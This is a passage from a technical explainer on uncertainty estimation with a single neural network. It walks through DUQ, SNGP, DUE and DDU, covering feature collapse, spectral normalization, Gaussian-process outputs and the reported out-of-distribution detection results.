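$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\lVert W_c\,h(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The length scale $\sigma$ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. For the image experiments, van Amersfoort and colleagues set $\sigma=0.1$. With this value, a mean squared difference of 0.001 between the entries of $W_c h(x)$ and $e_c$ gives a score of 0.95, a difference of 0.02 gives 0.37, and a difference of 0.1 gives 0.007. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and that score is also the measure of certainty. The scores need not add up to 1, so an input far from all centroids gets a score near 0 for every class. Each class has its own matrix $W_c$ so that different classes can ignore different properties of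 the input.

Training minimizes the loss

$$L=-\sum_c\Big[y_c\log K_c+(1-y_c)\log(1-K_c)\Big],$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This pulls each training example toward its own centroid and pushes it away from the rest. The term $-\log K_c$ is the squared distance divided by a constant, so the pull gets stronger as the distance grows. In older RBF networks, the loss flattened out and training stalled.

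The centroids were another source of instability. DUQ computes each centroid as a running average of $W_c h(x)$ over the training examples of its class. In the image experiments, the running totals behind this average keep 99.9% of their old value at every step, so a single batch hardly moves a centroid. The loss would still push the centroids further and further apart, so DUQ penalizes large weights to prevent this.

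None of these parts controls where unfamiliar inputs go. For this, DUQ adds a *gradient penalty* to the loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c(x)\Big\rVert^2-1\right)^2$$

The gradient describes how quickly the sum of the scores changes when the input changes. The penalty is zero when the gradient's squared length is 1, and it grows as the squared length moves away from 1 in either direction. Penalizing larger gradients makes the network *smooth*, so small changes to a photograph do not cause large changes in the scores, which helps it classify new photographs. Penalizing smaller gradients makes it *sensitive*, so the scores change when the input changes.

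Smoothness alone does not prevent feature collapse, because a function that gives every input the same output is perfectly smooth. For such a function, a one-sided penalty, $\lambda\max(0,\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c\rVert^2-1)$, is zero, while the two-sided penalty is $\lambda$. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports a related problem. Classifiers trained to withstand small input changes became more vulnerable to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction.

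Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the lower side speculative, because the gradient covers only one direction at each input. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, so the sum of the scores can stay constant along the other 3,071 independent directions. In the example with two numbers, a score with a slope of 1 in $x_1$ and 0 in $x_2$ would incur no penalty even though it ignores $x_2$. They therefore justify the two-sided penalty by its results in their experiments.

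### The two-moons test

The two-moons dataset consists of points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Because each input is only two numbers, researchers can plot the classifier's uncertainty across the whole plane. A classifier that recognizes unfamiliar inputs should be certain on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else, including the gap between them.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 points. A deep ensemble was uncertain only near the line separating the classes. All of its members had learned nearly the same diagonal boundary, so they agreed even far from the data. DUQ with the two-sided penalty was certain on the crescents and became uncertain away from them in all directions.

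Without a gradient penalty, DUQ was certain even very far from the data, so measuring distances to centroids in the output layer was not enough. A one-sided penalty did not help, and in both cases regions of high certainty extended out from the crescents. Replacing the feature layers with a reversible network, which cannot map two inputs to the same features, also gave good results. Together, these experiments suggest that the overconfidence came from information lost before the output layer.

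The 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues shows the collapse directly, using two round clusters of points instead of crescents. It also plots the features the network produces for a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained network squashed the plane almost onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. With distance-preserving constraints, the points kept their relative positions.

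The two-moons test is easy in some respects. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that an ordinary Gaussian process without a neural network also produces the ideal picture. DUQ's picture looked right only with a small length scale, although the length scale did not affect accuracy. Distance in the plane also has an obvious meaning, unlike distance between photographs. The reversible network illustrates the gap between the two settings, because van Amersfoort and colleagues could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty from such networks on larger datasets.

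### Results on images

For the first image test, DUQ learned to classify FashionMNIST, a collection of small grayscale pictures of clothing, and had to separate these from MNIST digits. In the second, it learned CIFAR-10 and had to separate it from SVHN. The AUROC for each method was as follows:

| Method | FashionMNIST vs. MNIST | CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
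| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| DUQ without gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with gradient penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |

On FashionMNIST, nearly all of the improvement over softmax came from the distance-based output. The penalty added little, and a stronger one ($\lambda=0.5$ instead of 0.05) reduced the AUROC to 0.932. A method based on generative models, which learn what whole images look like, outperformed DUQ with an AUROC of 0.994, but such models take more computation to train.

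The case for the penalty rests mainly on CIFAR-10, where adding it took DUQ from worse than plain softmax to better. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that because the photographs within each CIFAR-10 class vary so much, the loss encourages the network to collapse more diverse inputs onto the centroids. The penalty lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and lengthened a pass through the training data from 27 seconds to 103, about as long as one pass for all five networks of an ensemble. At prediction time, DUQ was only 25% slower than a single softmax network.

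Choosing $\lambda$ using the OOD test set would be unfair, since nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs will look like. For FashionMNIST, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose it using a third dataset of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, they used no unfamiliar images and chose the value at which DUQ's uncertainty best separated its correct predictions from its wrong ones.

Later experiments with a larger network, a Wide ResNet, cast doubt on DUQ's advantage over softmax. The 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues reports an AUROC of 0.940 for DUQ and 0.932 for softmax on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite order over 25 runs, with 0.937 for DUQ and 0.944 for softmax. The gap was wider when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, with 0.859 for DUQ and 0.894 for softmax. The survey by Gillis and Trappenberg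 cites a warning by Postels and others that the reliability of single-network methods is sensitive to architecture and training.

### Neural collapse

Feature collapse is easy to confuse with *neural collapse*, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) described the same year. Developers often keep training a network after it classifies every training example correctly, because the loss can still fall. Papyan and colleagues found that during this phase the features of all training examples in a class shrink toward the class mean. The class means spread out until every pair is separated by the same angle, about 96° for ten classes. The output layer's weights line up with the class means, and the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean. They observed this in three kinds of network on seven datasets,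 and accuracy on new images improved at the same time.

Neural collapse concerns the spread of familiar inputs within a class, whereas feature collapse concerns where unfamiliar inputs land. Either can occur without the other. The single feature $h=x_1$ discards all information about $x_2$, but familiar inputs stay spread out, so there is no neural collapse. Conversely, the features of a trained class may shrink to a point while unfamiliar inputs land somewhere else. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a detector, NeCo, that relies on the observation that, under neural collapse, the features of OOD inputs tend to be nearly perpendicular to those of familiar ones. According to *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), neural collapse does not carry over fully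 from the training set to test images.

Papers disagree about how neural collapse affects OOD detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that an extra loss that forced each class into a tighter cluster made detection worse. It also found that rescaling all feature vectors to the same length helped, even though this makes neural collapse happen earlier. It cites experiments by Haas and others as support. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that neural collapse harms detection and that rescaling partly reverses the harm.

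Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish the two kinds of collapse but use one as a warning sign of the other. They divide each layer's within-class variation by its total variation and regard the layer as collapsed if the ratio is below 0.2. They then attach a distance-aware output to an earlier layer that has not collapsed. In their illustration, a network trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of a mouse. The mouse's features are still far from the cats' features in the middle layers and coincide with them only near the end.

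DUQ's loss also encourages neural collapse, because it is lowest when every training example lies exactly on its class centroid and far from the other centroids. The gradient penalty counteracts this. At the centroid, the score $K_c$ is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero, and the other scores are nearly flat because they are close to zero. The two-sided penalty is then close to $\lambda$, which pushes training examples slightly away from their centroids.

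### Ambiguous inputs

DUQ measures uncertainty by the highest class score, which can be low either because an input lies between classes or because it is far from all of them. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits uses $\sigma=0.1$ and the average squared difference between the centroids for 3 and 8 is 0.4. If we ignore the class matrices, a digit exactly halfway between them has an average squared difference of 0.1 from each, so its highest score is 0.007. A picture of a shoe, far from every centroid, scores about 0. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that DUQ therefore gives familiar but ambiguous inputs much the same uncertainty as unfamiliar ones.

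Van Amersfoort and colleagues argue that DUQ can represent ambiguity by placing the centroids of easily confused classes close together. If the squared difference between the centroids for 3 and 8 were 0.02 instead of 0.4, the digit between them would score 0.78. In a test with two overlapping classes, DUQ was more uncertain where they overlapped. But a slightly unusual 3 could also score 0.78, and van Amersfoort and colleagues concede that they have no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The distinction matters when a developer uses the scores to decide which images a person should label next, because labels for digits that nobody can read reliably mostly add noise. The software library *probly* (2026) still implements DUQ with the highest score as its only measure.

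## SNGP: a Gaussian-process output on distance-preserving layers

DUQ discourages feature collapse with a training penalty but sets no limit on how close together the layers can map different inputs. The *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP), from the same year, restricts the layers' weights directly. Its output layer also compares an input's features with those of the training examples in general, whereas DUQ compares them with one centroid per class. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) arrive at this design by asking what a classifier should predict for an input about which its training data contain no information.

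### The best prediction when the label could be anything

A chatbot may be built to handle a fixed list of weather requests, but users can type anything. Its training data constrain the right label for a weather request but not for a message on another topic. Liu and colleagues treat this as a game between the model and nature. The model assigns a probability to each of $K$ labels, and nature then chooses the true labels. Nature may choose any labels outside the training domain, the kind of inputs that the training data cover, but inside it must follow the distribution that produced the data. The model uses a *minimax* strategy, which minimizes its loss against nature's worst choice.

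The loss has to reward accurate probabilities. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, does not do this, because a classifier that ignores its input and always reports the class frequencies has no such gap. Liu and colleagues use strictly proper scoring rules instead, which are losses that only the true probabilities minimize. One of them is the Brier score,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y_k)^2,$$

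where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

Suppose there are ten classes and the input lies outside the training domain. If the model gives 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others, the score is 1.81 when one of the nine unlikely classes is correct. If the model gives every class 10%, the score is 0.90 whichever class is correct. No other prediction has a better worst case. When class $j$ is correct, the score equals $1-2p_j+\sum_k p_k^2$. An uneven prediction gives at least one of the $K$ classes a probability below $1/K$, which makes $-2p_j$ larger if that class is correct, and it also increases the sum of squares. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a wider family of scores that includes the logarithmic loss used in ordinary training.

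Inside the training domain the model should keep the prediction it has learned, $p_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)$. If $q(x)$ is the probability that $x$ comes from inside the domain, the best overall prediction is

$$p(y\mid x)=q(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y\mid x)+\big(1-q(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}.$$

For example, suppose there are ten classes, the classifier has learned to give "cat" a probability of 95%, and $q(x)$ is 0.4. The best prediction then gives "cat" a probability of 44%.

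The result takes $q(x)$ as known, so it doesn't show how to build a classifier. It also assumes an adversarial nature, which is often too pessimistic. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the 2020 paper, gives the example of a CIFAR-10 classifier that receives an image of a pickup truck. CIFAR-10 has no class for pickup trucks, but it has one for trucks, so leaning toward "truck" is more sensible than treating all ten classes as equally likely. The same objection applies to covariate shift, where a uniform prediction would discard a correct answer.

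### The definition of distance awareness

Liu and colleagues prove that the best prediction depends on the probability $q(x)$. This is weaker than their claim that distance awareness is necessary for good uncertainty estimates, because $q(x)$ could also be estimated with a density model of the training inputs instead of from distance to them.

Under their definition, a classifier is *input distance aware* if some measure of its uncertainty $u(x)$, such as the entropy or the variance of its prediction, satisfies

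$$u(x)=v\big(d(x)\big),\qquad d(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_X^2,$$

where $v$ is a monotonic function and the average runs over inputs $x'$ from the training domain.

Averaging squared distances over the training inputs can make a point in an empty gap count as closer to the data than a training input. Suppose that inputs are single numbers and that half of the training inputs are −3 and half are 3. The average squared distance is 9 for an input of 0 and 18 for an input of 3. The 2022 version drops the square, which makes 0 and 3 equally close. But a Gaussian process, Liu and colleagues' standard example of a distance-aware model, has high uncertainty at 0 and low uncertainty at 3, because its uncertainty depends mostly on nearby training examples. The useful property is therefore that uncertainty rises as an input moves away from its nearest training examples.

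The subscript $X$ stands for a metric on inputs, and the definition depends on which metric is used. Liu and colleagues require a meaningful metric but do not specify one. For sentences, they want a distance that reflects differences in meaning, not the number of changed words. Rephrasing a sentence can change many words but little of the meaning, while adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning. Pixel distance has a similar weakness, which also limited the RBF network that Hein and colleagues analyzed.

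The 2022 version argues that preserving a surface distance, such as the distance between pixels, also preserves the meaningful distance to some degree, as long as the ratio between the two stays within limits. Suppose the meaningful distance is always between a hundredth of the surface distance and a hundred times it. A network that changes surface distances by a factor between 0.5 and 2 then changes meaningful distances by a factor between 0.005 and 200, which rules out complete collapse but little else. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, acknowledge that distance between raw inputs may mean little, but argue that training gives the network an incentive to find features whose distances mean more. This incentive doesn't cover the properties that feature collapse concerns, because those don't help predict the training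 labels.

In a network with hidden layers $h$, distance awareness has two requirements. The output layer's uncertainty must reflect distances between features, and the hidden layers must preserve distances between inputs. Liu and colleagues express the requirement on the hidden layers with the *bi-Lipschitz* condition,

$$L_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_X\ \le\ \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\ \le\ L_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert_X,$$

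with fixed factors $0<L_1<L_2$. The upper bound guarantees the smoothness, and the lower bound the sensitivity, that DUQ's gradient penalty only encourages.

### Why residual blocks help

Many modern networks consist of *residual blocks*, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it:

$$h_l(x)=x+g_l(x).$$

The correction $g_l$ is *α-Lipschitz* if it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the correction cannot completely cancel the difference between two inputs. For example, a block with $\alpha=0.5$ changes a distance to no less than half its original value, reached by $g(x)=-0.5x$, and no more than 1.5 times that value, reached by $g(x)=0.5x$. A block with $\alpha=1$ can collapse totally, since $g(x)=-x$ makes it map every input to 0.

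Proposition 1 of Liu and colleagues, which adapts an earlier result, applies this block by block. For a chain of $n$ blocks whose corrections are all α-Lipschitz, the bi-Lipschitz condition holds with

$$L_1=(1-\alpha)^{n},\qquad L_2=(1+\alpha)^{n}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and ten blocks, $L_1$ is about 0.001 and $L_2$ about 58, so two inputs at a distance of 1 could have features anywhere from 0.001 to 58 apart. The proposition excludes exact collapse, but features 0.001 apart are the same for most practical purposes. With $\alpha=0.1$ the bounds are 0.35 and 2.6, which is a useful guarantee, but the blocks can then change their inputs only slightly, so the network has trouble learning complicated functions. A trained network may preserve distances much better than these worst-case bounds imply.

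### Spectral normalization

SNGP limits $\alpha$ with *spectral normalization*. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. An activation function $\sigma$ such as ReLU never stretches distances, so the correction $g(x)=\sigma(Wx+b)$ stretches them by at most the spectral norm of $W$.

*Power iteration* estimates the norm cheaply. It starts with an arbitrary vector and repeatedly multiplies it by $W$ and by the transpose of $W$. Each round favors the direction that $W$ stretches most. If $W$ multiplies one coordinate by 3 and leaves another unchanged, for instance, the vector (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) after one round and (81, 1) after two, and it soon points almost entirely along the first coordinate, where the stretch is 3. Weights change little between training steps, so one round per step is enough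 to keep the estimate current. After each step, SNGP replaces $W$ with

$$\frac{c}{\hat\lambda}\,W\quad\text{if }\hat\lambda>c,$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the estimated norm and $c$ is the chosen limit. Otherwise it leaves $W$ alone. With $c=0.95$, the matrix in the example would multiply the two coordinates by 0.95 and 0.32.

Liu and colleagues prefer spectral normalization to DUQ's two-sided gradient penalty because pushing the gradient of $x+g(x)$ toward length 1 can also push $g$ toward zero, so that each block returns its input nearly unchanged.

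In practice SNGP does not meet the conditions of Proposition 1. For the Wide ResNet in their image experiments, Liu and colleagues set $c=6$ because smaller values made the network less accurate. At $\alpha=6$ the proposition gives no lower bound, and a correction could cancel its input. Since spectral normalization changes only matrices above the limit, a limit of 6 may leave many layers untouched. Liu and colleagues suggest that their estimate of the norm is imprecise for convolutional layers, and that dropout and batch normalization rescale the blocks in uncontrolled ways. They also leave open whether some other mechanism accounts for the benefits. When they adapted BERT, a language model, to classify sentences, they normalized only one layer near the output. They argue that after its original training BERT already preserves distances well, and that restricting the other layers might make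 it less accurate.

After training, batch normalization multiplies each channel (one of the arrays of numbers that a convolutional layer outputs) by a fixed factor, the channel's learned scale divided by its standard deviation. A channel with a learned scale of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, is multiplied by 12. Van Amersfoort and colleagues later measured these factors in ordinary trained Wide ResNets and found values up to about 12, with 95% above 1. SNGP applies spectral normalization only to the convolutions, so batch normalization can undo the limits this sets.

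Image classifiers reduce thousands of pixel values to a few hundred features, so even perfect control of the weights would not preserve every distance. The 2022 version calls strict distance preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable" and aims to preserve distances approximately.

### The Gaussian-process output

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any data, SNGP assumes that each logit is 0 on average, with a variance of 1, and that the logits of two inputs are similar if their features are close. The *kernel* measures how similar:

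$$k(h,h')=e^{-\lVert h-h'\rVert^2/2}.$$

Each training example changes nearby predictions and reduces their uncertainty. For a single training example measured without noise, the variance at a distance $d$ is $1-e^{-d^2}$, which is 0 at the example, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The predicted logit also falls toward 0 with distance, to 61% of its value at the example for $d=1$ and 14% for $d=2$. Far from all training examples, every class has a logit near 0 and a variance near 1, so the softmax gives nearly equal probabilities, in line with the minimax argument.

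An exact Gaussian process compares all pairs of training examples. For the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 that means a table of 2.5 billion numbers, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples. SNGP avoids this by converting the feature vector $h$ into $D$ new numbers, its *random Fourier features*:

$$\Phi(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh+b).$$

The entries of $W$ come from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ are random angles between 0 and $2\pi$, and both stay fixed during training. When two inputs have similar features, their cosines nearly match. When their features are far apart, the products of their cosines tend to cancel out. The inner product $\Phi(h)\cdot\Phi(h')$ therefore approximates the kernel. In the image experiments $D$ was 1,024, which gives a typical error of about 0.03 for features that are far apart.

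The logit of class $k$ is then a linear function, $\Phi(h)\cdot\beta_k$, and ordinary training can learn the weights $\beta_k$ together with the rest of the network. The cosines are bounded, unlike ReLU features, so the logits are bounded too, and confidence cannot approach 1 just because an input is extremely large.

To obtain the variance, SNGP applies a Laplace approximation, the method that Kristiadi and colleagues used for an ordinary last layer. One pass through the training data gives each class a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ for its weights:

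$$\Sigma_k^{-1}=I+\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^{\top}.$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model assigns to class $k$ for training example $i$. The identity matrix $I$ represents the uncertainty before training, and each example reduces it in the direction of that example's random features. An example that the model is unsure about, with $p_{ik}=0.5$, has a weight of 0.25, while one with $p_{ik}=0.99$ has a weight of about 0.01.

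For a new input, SNGP computes the mean logit $\Phi\cdot\beta_k$ and the variance $\Phi^{\top}\Sigma_k\Phi$. The 2020 version draws ten random sets of logits from the resulting normal distributions and averages their softmax probabilities. The 2022 version instead divides each logit by a factor that grows with its variance, an approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues applied to two classes. Both versions run the network only once per input. On CIFAR-10, SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 3.9 for the plain network and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten.

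Before computing the random features, SNGP's implementation applies layer normalization to $h$, which weakens distance awareness by removing differences in scale. If an unfamiliar input's features are all 1,000 times those of a training photograph, the Gaussian process gives both inputs the same variance.

### Two-dimensional tests and the strangeness score

Liu and colleagues repeated the two-moons test with a network of 12 residual layers and added a dataset of two ovals, with a separate cluster of points left out of training. A deep ensemble was confident about that cluster. A network with a Gaussian-process output but no spectral normalization was still uncertain mostly near the boundary between the classes, which suggests that its hidden layers had discarded information. SNGP's uncertainty resembled that of a Gaussian process applied directly to the points. The network in these tests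 turns two input numbers into 128, so unlike an image classifier, it does not need to lose information.

The plots also depended on the measure of uncertainty. The variance of the logits followed distance from the data, while the class probabilities were affected more by the boundary between the classes. Subsequent tests on images in the 2020 paper used neither but the *Dempster–Shafer* score,

$$u(x)=\frac{K}{K+\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

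where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Unlike softmax confidence, this score falls when all logits rise together. Suppose a digit classifier gives logits of 5 to both 3 and 8 for an ambiguous digit and 0 to all the other classes. For a shoe, it gives 0 to all ten classes. Softmax confidence is low in both cases, at 49% and 10%. The Dempster–Shafer score is 0.03 for the digit and 0.5 for the shoe, so it separates an ambiguous familiar input from an unfamiliar one, which DUQ's single score could not do.

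SNGP does not model noise in the labels. Fortuin and colleagues address this with HetSNGP, which adds a second source of randomness to the logits. The size of this noise depends on the input, and the noise can be correlated between classes that people often confuse, such as similar breeds of dog. They also point out that SNGP's variance covers uncertainty only about the output layer, not about the weights that compute the features, so they combine their method with ensembles.

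### What each half contributes

The experiments compare SNGP with two reduced versions, one with spectral normalization but an ordinary output layer, and one with the Gaussian-process output but no spectral normalization. For images, the 2020 paper reports AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. An AUPR of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance when there are as many OOD inputs as familiar ones, as in the comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100.

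CLINC contains requests to a digital assistant that covers 150 services, and requests that none of those services can handle. All figures are averages over ten training runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100, AUPR (2020) | CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100, AUROC (2022) | CLINC, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.835 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.922 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.887 | 0.902 | 0.941 |
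| SNGP | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.969 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.964 |

In the 2020 image results, the Gaussian-process output and the distance-preserving layers each helped, and the combination did better than an ensemble that took six times as long to make a prediction. SNGP was nearly as accurate as the plain network, at 95.9% compared with 96.0%. The full method's advantage over the Gaussian process alone was 0.018, with a reported uncertainty of 0.01 on each method's figure.

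In the 2022 results this advantage disappears. SNGP and the version without spectral normalization both have an AUROC of 0.902, and the ensemble beats them. Against SVHN house numbers, the version without spectral normalization is slightly ahead of SNGP, at 0.964 compared with 0.960, and spectral normalization alone does no better than the plain network. The newer figures use softmax confidence instead of the Dempster–Shafer score, AUROC instead of AUPR and a different way of turning variance into probabilities, so the reason for the change is unclear. The choice of score has a large effect by itself, since SNGP's AUROC against SVHN was 0.984 with Dempster–Shafer, compared with 0.960 with softmax confidence.

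The Gaussian-process output is therefore better supported than spectral normalization, at least for photographs. A spectral-norm limit of 6 may be too loose to matter, or residual blocks may preserve enough information without normalization. On CLINC, both components appear to help, but normalization applies to only one layer of BERT, so the gain is weak evidence for the theory about preserving distances through a whole network.

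The clearest support for combining spectral normalization with a Gaussian-process output comes from DNA sequences. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on ten classes of bacteria and tested how well it detected sequences from 60 classes discovered later. The plain network had an AUROC of 0.640. Spectral normalization alone raised it to 0.658, the Gaussian process alone to 0.654, and both together to 0.672, about the same as an ensemble's 0.671. The improvement is consistent but small, and all five detectors miss many unfamiliar bacteria.

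Data augmentation helped more than SNGP on photographs. It trains the network on altered copies of each image, such as rotated versions, with the same label. When Liu and colleagues trained a plain network with an augmentation method called AugMix, it separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.902 for SNGP without AugMix. Combining the two reached only 0.925. Their explanation is that augmentation provides knowledge about which changes matter, whereas spectral normalization treats all directions in pixel space alike. This brings back the problem of the metric, because the people who choose the alterations partly define what makes two photographs similar.

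### DUE and inducing points

Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed a related method, *deterministic uncertainty estimation* (DUE), in their 2021 paper on feature collapse. It keeps the residual blocks and spectral normalization but also normalizes the batch-normalization layers, with a limit of 3. Instead of random Fourier features, its Gaussian process uses *inducing points*, which are artificial examples in feature space that represent the training set. They start at the centers of clusters in the features, and training adjusts their positions to keep the approximation close to the full Gaussian process. Ten points, as many as there are classes, were enough for CIFAR-10. One pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary classifier.

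The argument against random features is that their uncertainty can vanish where there are no data. Suppose there are 1,000 random features and the training examples cover all 1,000 directions evenly. In a regression problem where each example has a weight of 1, 1,000 examples reduce the variance from 1 to about 0.5, and a million reduce it to about 0.001. An unfamiliar input is represented in the same 1,000 directions, so its variance falls too. Real training examples cover the directions unevenly, but they still reduce the variance in directions that distant inputs share.

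Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a function of one variable and no training data between −3 and 3. SNGP was very uncertain in this gap after training on 1,000 points, but after a million points it was as certain there as on the data. DUE stayed uncertain in the gap in both cases. In classification the problem should develop more slowly, because examples that the model already classifies confidently have little weight.

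Inducing points also have weaknesses. For the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues trained both approximations on a similar problem. Random features gave predictions close to those of an exact Gaussian process, with some ripples. With inducing points, predictions away from the data depended on where the inducing points lay instead of returning to 0, though Liu and colleagues add that newer versions of the technique may fix this. Each group's example shows a weakness in the other group's method, and neither involves a neural network trained on real images.

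Van Amersfoort and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.958 for DUE, 0.940 for SNGP and 0.967 for an ensemble of five models at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN. But Liu and colleagues report 0.960 for SNGP on the same datasets in the 2022 version of their paper. The two SNGP results differ by as much as the first group's results for SNGP and DUE, so these experiments do not establish which output layer is better.

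DUE also works for regression, unlike DUQ. In one test, the model had to predict how much each individual would benefit from a treatment, using about 750 cases derived from a study of infant health. Van Amersfoort and colleagues passed 10% of the cases to a hypothetical expert and measured the error on the rest. The error was 0.91 when they chose those cases at random and 0.48 when they chose the ones DUE was most uncertain about. For an ensemble of five networks, the errors were 1.14 and 0.76 respectively. This tests whether the uncertainty improves a decision, which measuring AUROC between two image collections does not. However, the inputs were short lists of measurements, for which distance is easier to interpret than for photographs.

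## DDU and an oracle test: what the density of features can and cannot reveal

SNGP and DUE replace the softmax layer with a Gaussian process and train it together with the rest of the network. Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether this replacement is necessary once the hidden layers roughly preserve distances. Their method, *deep deterministic uncertainty* (DDU), keeps an ordinary softmax classifier and, after training, measures how dense the training examples are around a new input in feature space.

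### One Gaussian per class

DDU first trains a network with residual blocks and spectral normalization, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Mukhoti and colleagues also made two changes that keep more information about the input. Where a residual network shrinks its image, the path that carries the input around the correction usually uses only one pixel in four. DDU averages all four instead. It also uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, whereas ReLU replaces them with zero.

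The second stage takes a single pass through the training data. For each class $c$ it computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$, the share $\pi_c$ of training examples in the class, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which describes how the features vary around their average. Together these define a density over feature vectors,

$$q(h)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_c,\Sigma_c),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of a Gaussian distribution. A low $q(h(x))$ signals epistemic uncertainty.

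Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features, and that among cats the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5. An input whose first feature is 3 units from the cat average is ordinary. An input whose second feature is 3 units off instead is six standard deviations away, and its density under the cat Gaussian is about 40 million times lower.

DDU descends from the *Mahalanobis score*, which Kimin Lee and others proposed for OOD detection in 2018:

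$$s(x)=-\min_c\,\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in standard deviations. In the example, the first input scores −1 and the second −36. The score uses one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. If DDU did the same, and the classes were equally common and well separated, the logarithm of its density would be a constant plus half the Mahalanobis score, so the two would rank inputs identically.

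Lee and others placed no constraint on how the network computes its features. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, Lee and others' competitive results depended on slightly altering each input, combining scores from several layers and tuning on examples of OOD data. DDU does none of this. In the CVPR 2023 version of their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues add that separate covariance matrices detect OOD inputs better than a shared one, but separate matrices need more data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs per class, and a Wide ResNet typically has 640 features, so each class's matrix can't be inverted without an adjustment, such as adding a small constant to its diagonal.

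### Ambiguous digits and Dirty-MNIST

DDU uses the feature density to detect unfamiliar inputs. If the density is low, the user should ignore the class probabilities. Otherwise, the softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. For a model trained on handwritten digits, a clear 3 has high density and low entropy, a scrawl between 3 and 8 has high density and high entropy, and a shoe should have low density.

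The Gaussians could also produce class probabilities through Bayes' rule, which would make the softmax layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues argue against this because the model that best describes where features lie is generally not the one that best predicts labels. In their example with three classes and 4% wrong labels, the fitted Gaussians show no uncertainty about a point that the label noise makes ambiguous. Temperature scaling can correct the softmax probabilities without changing the density.

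Softmax entropy alone cannot measure both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble's averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit for both the scrawl and the shoe. For the scrawl, all of it is aleatoric, so the individual networks' predictions also have an average entropy of 1 bit. For the shoe, 0.6 bits come from disagreement between the networks, so their individual predictions have an average entropy of only 0.4 bits. At least one network must then have lower entropy on the shoe than on the scrawl. If that were the only network trained, the shoe would look less suspicious than the scrawl. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that the entropy of a single softmax network on unfamiliar inputs is inconsistent, and can be low, high or anything in between.

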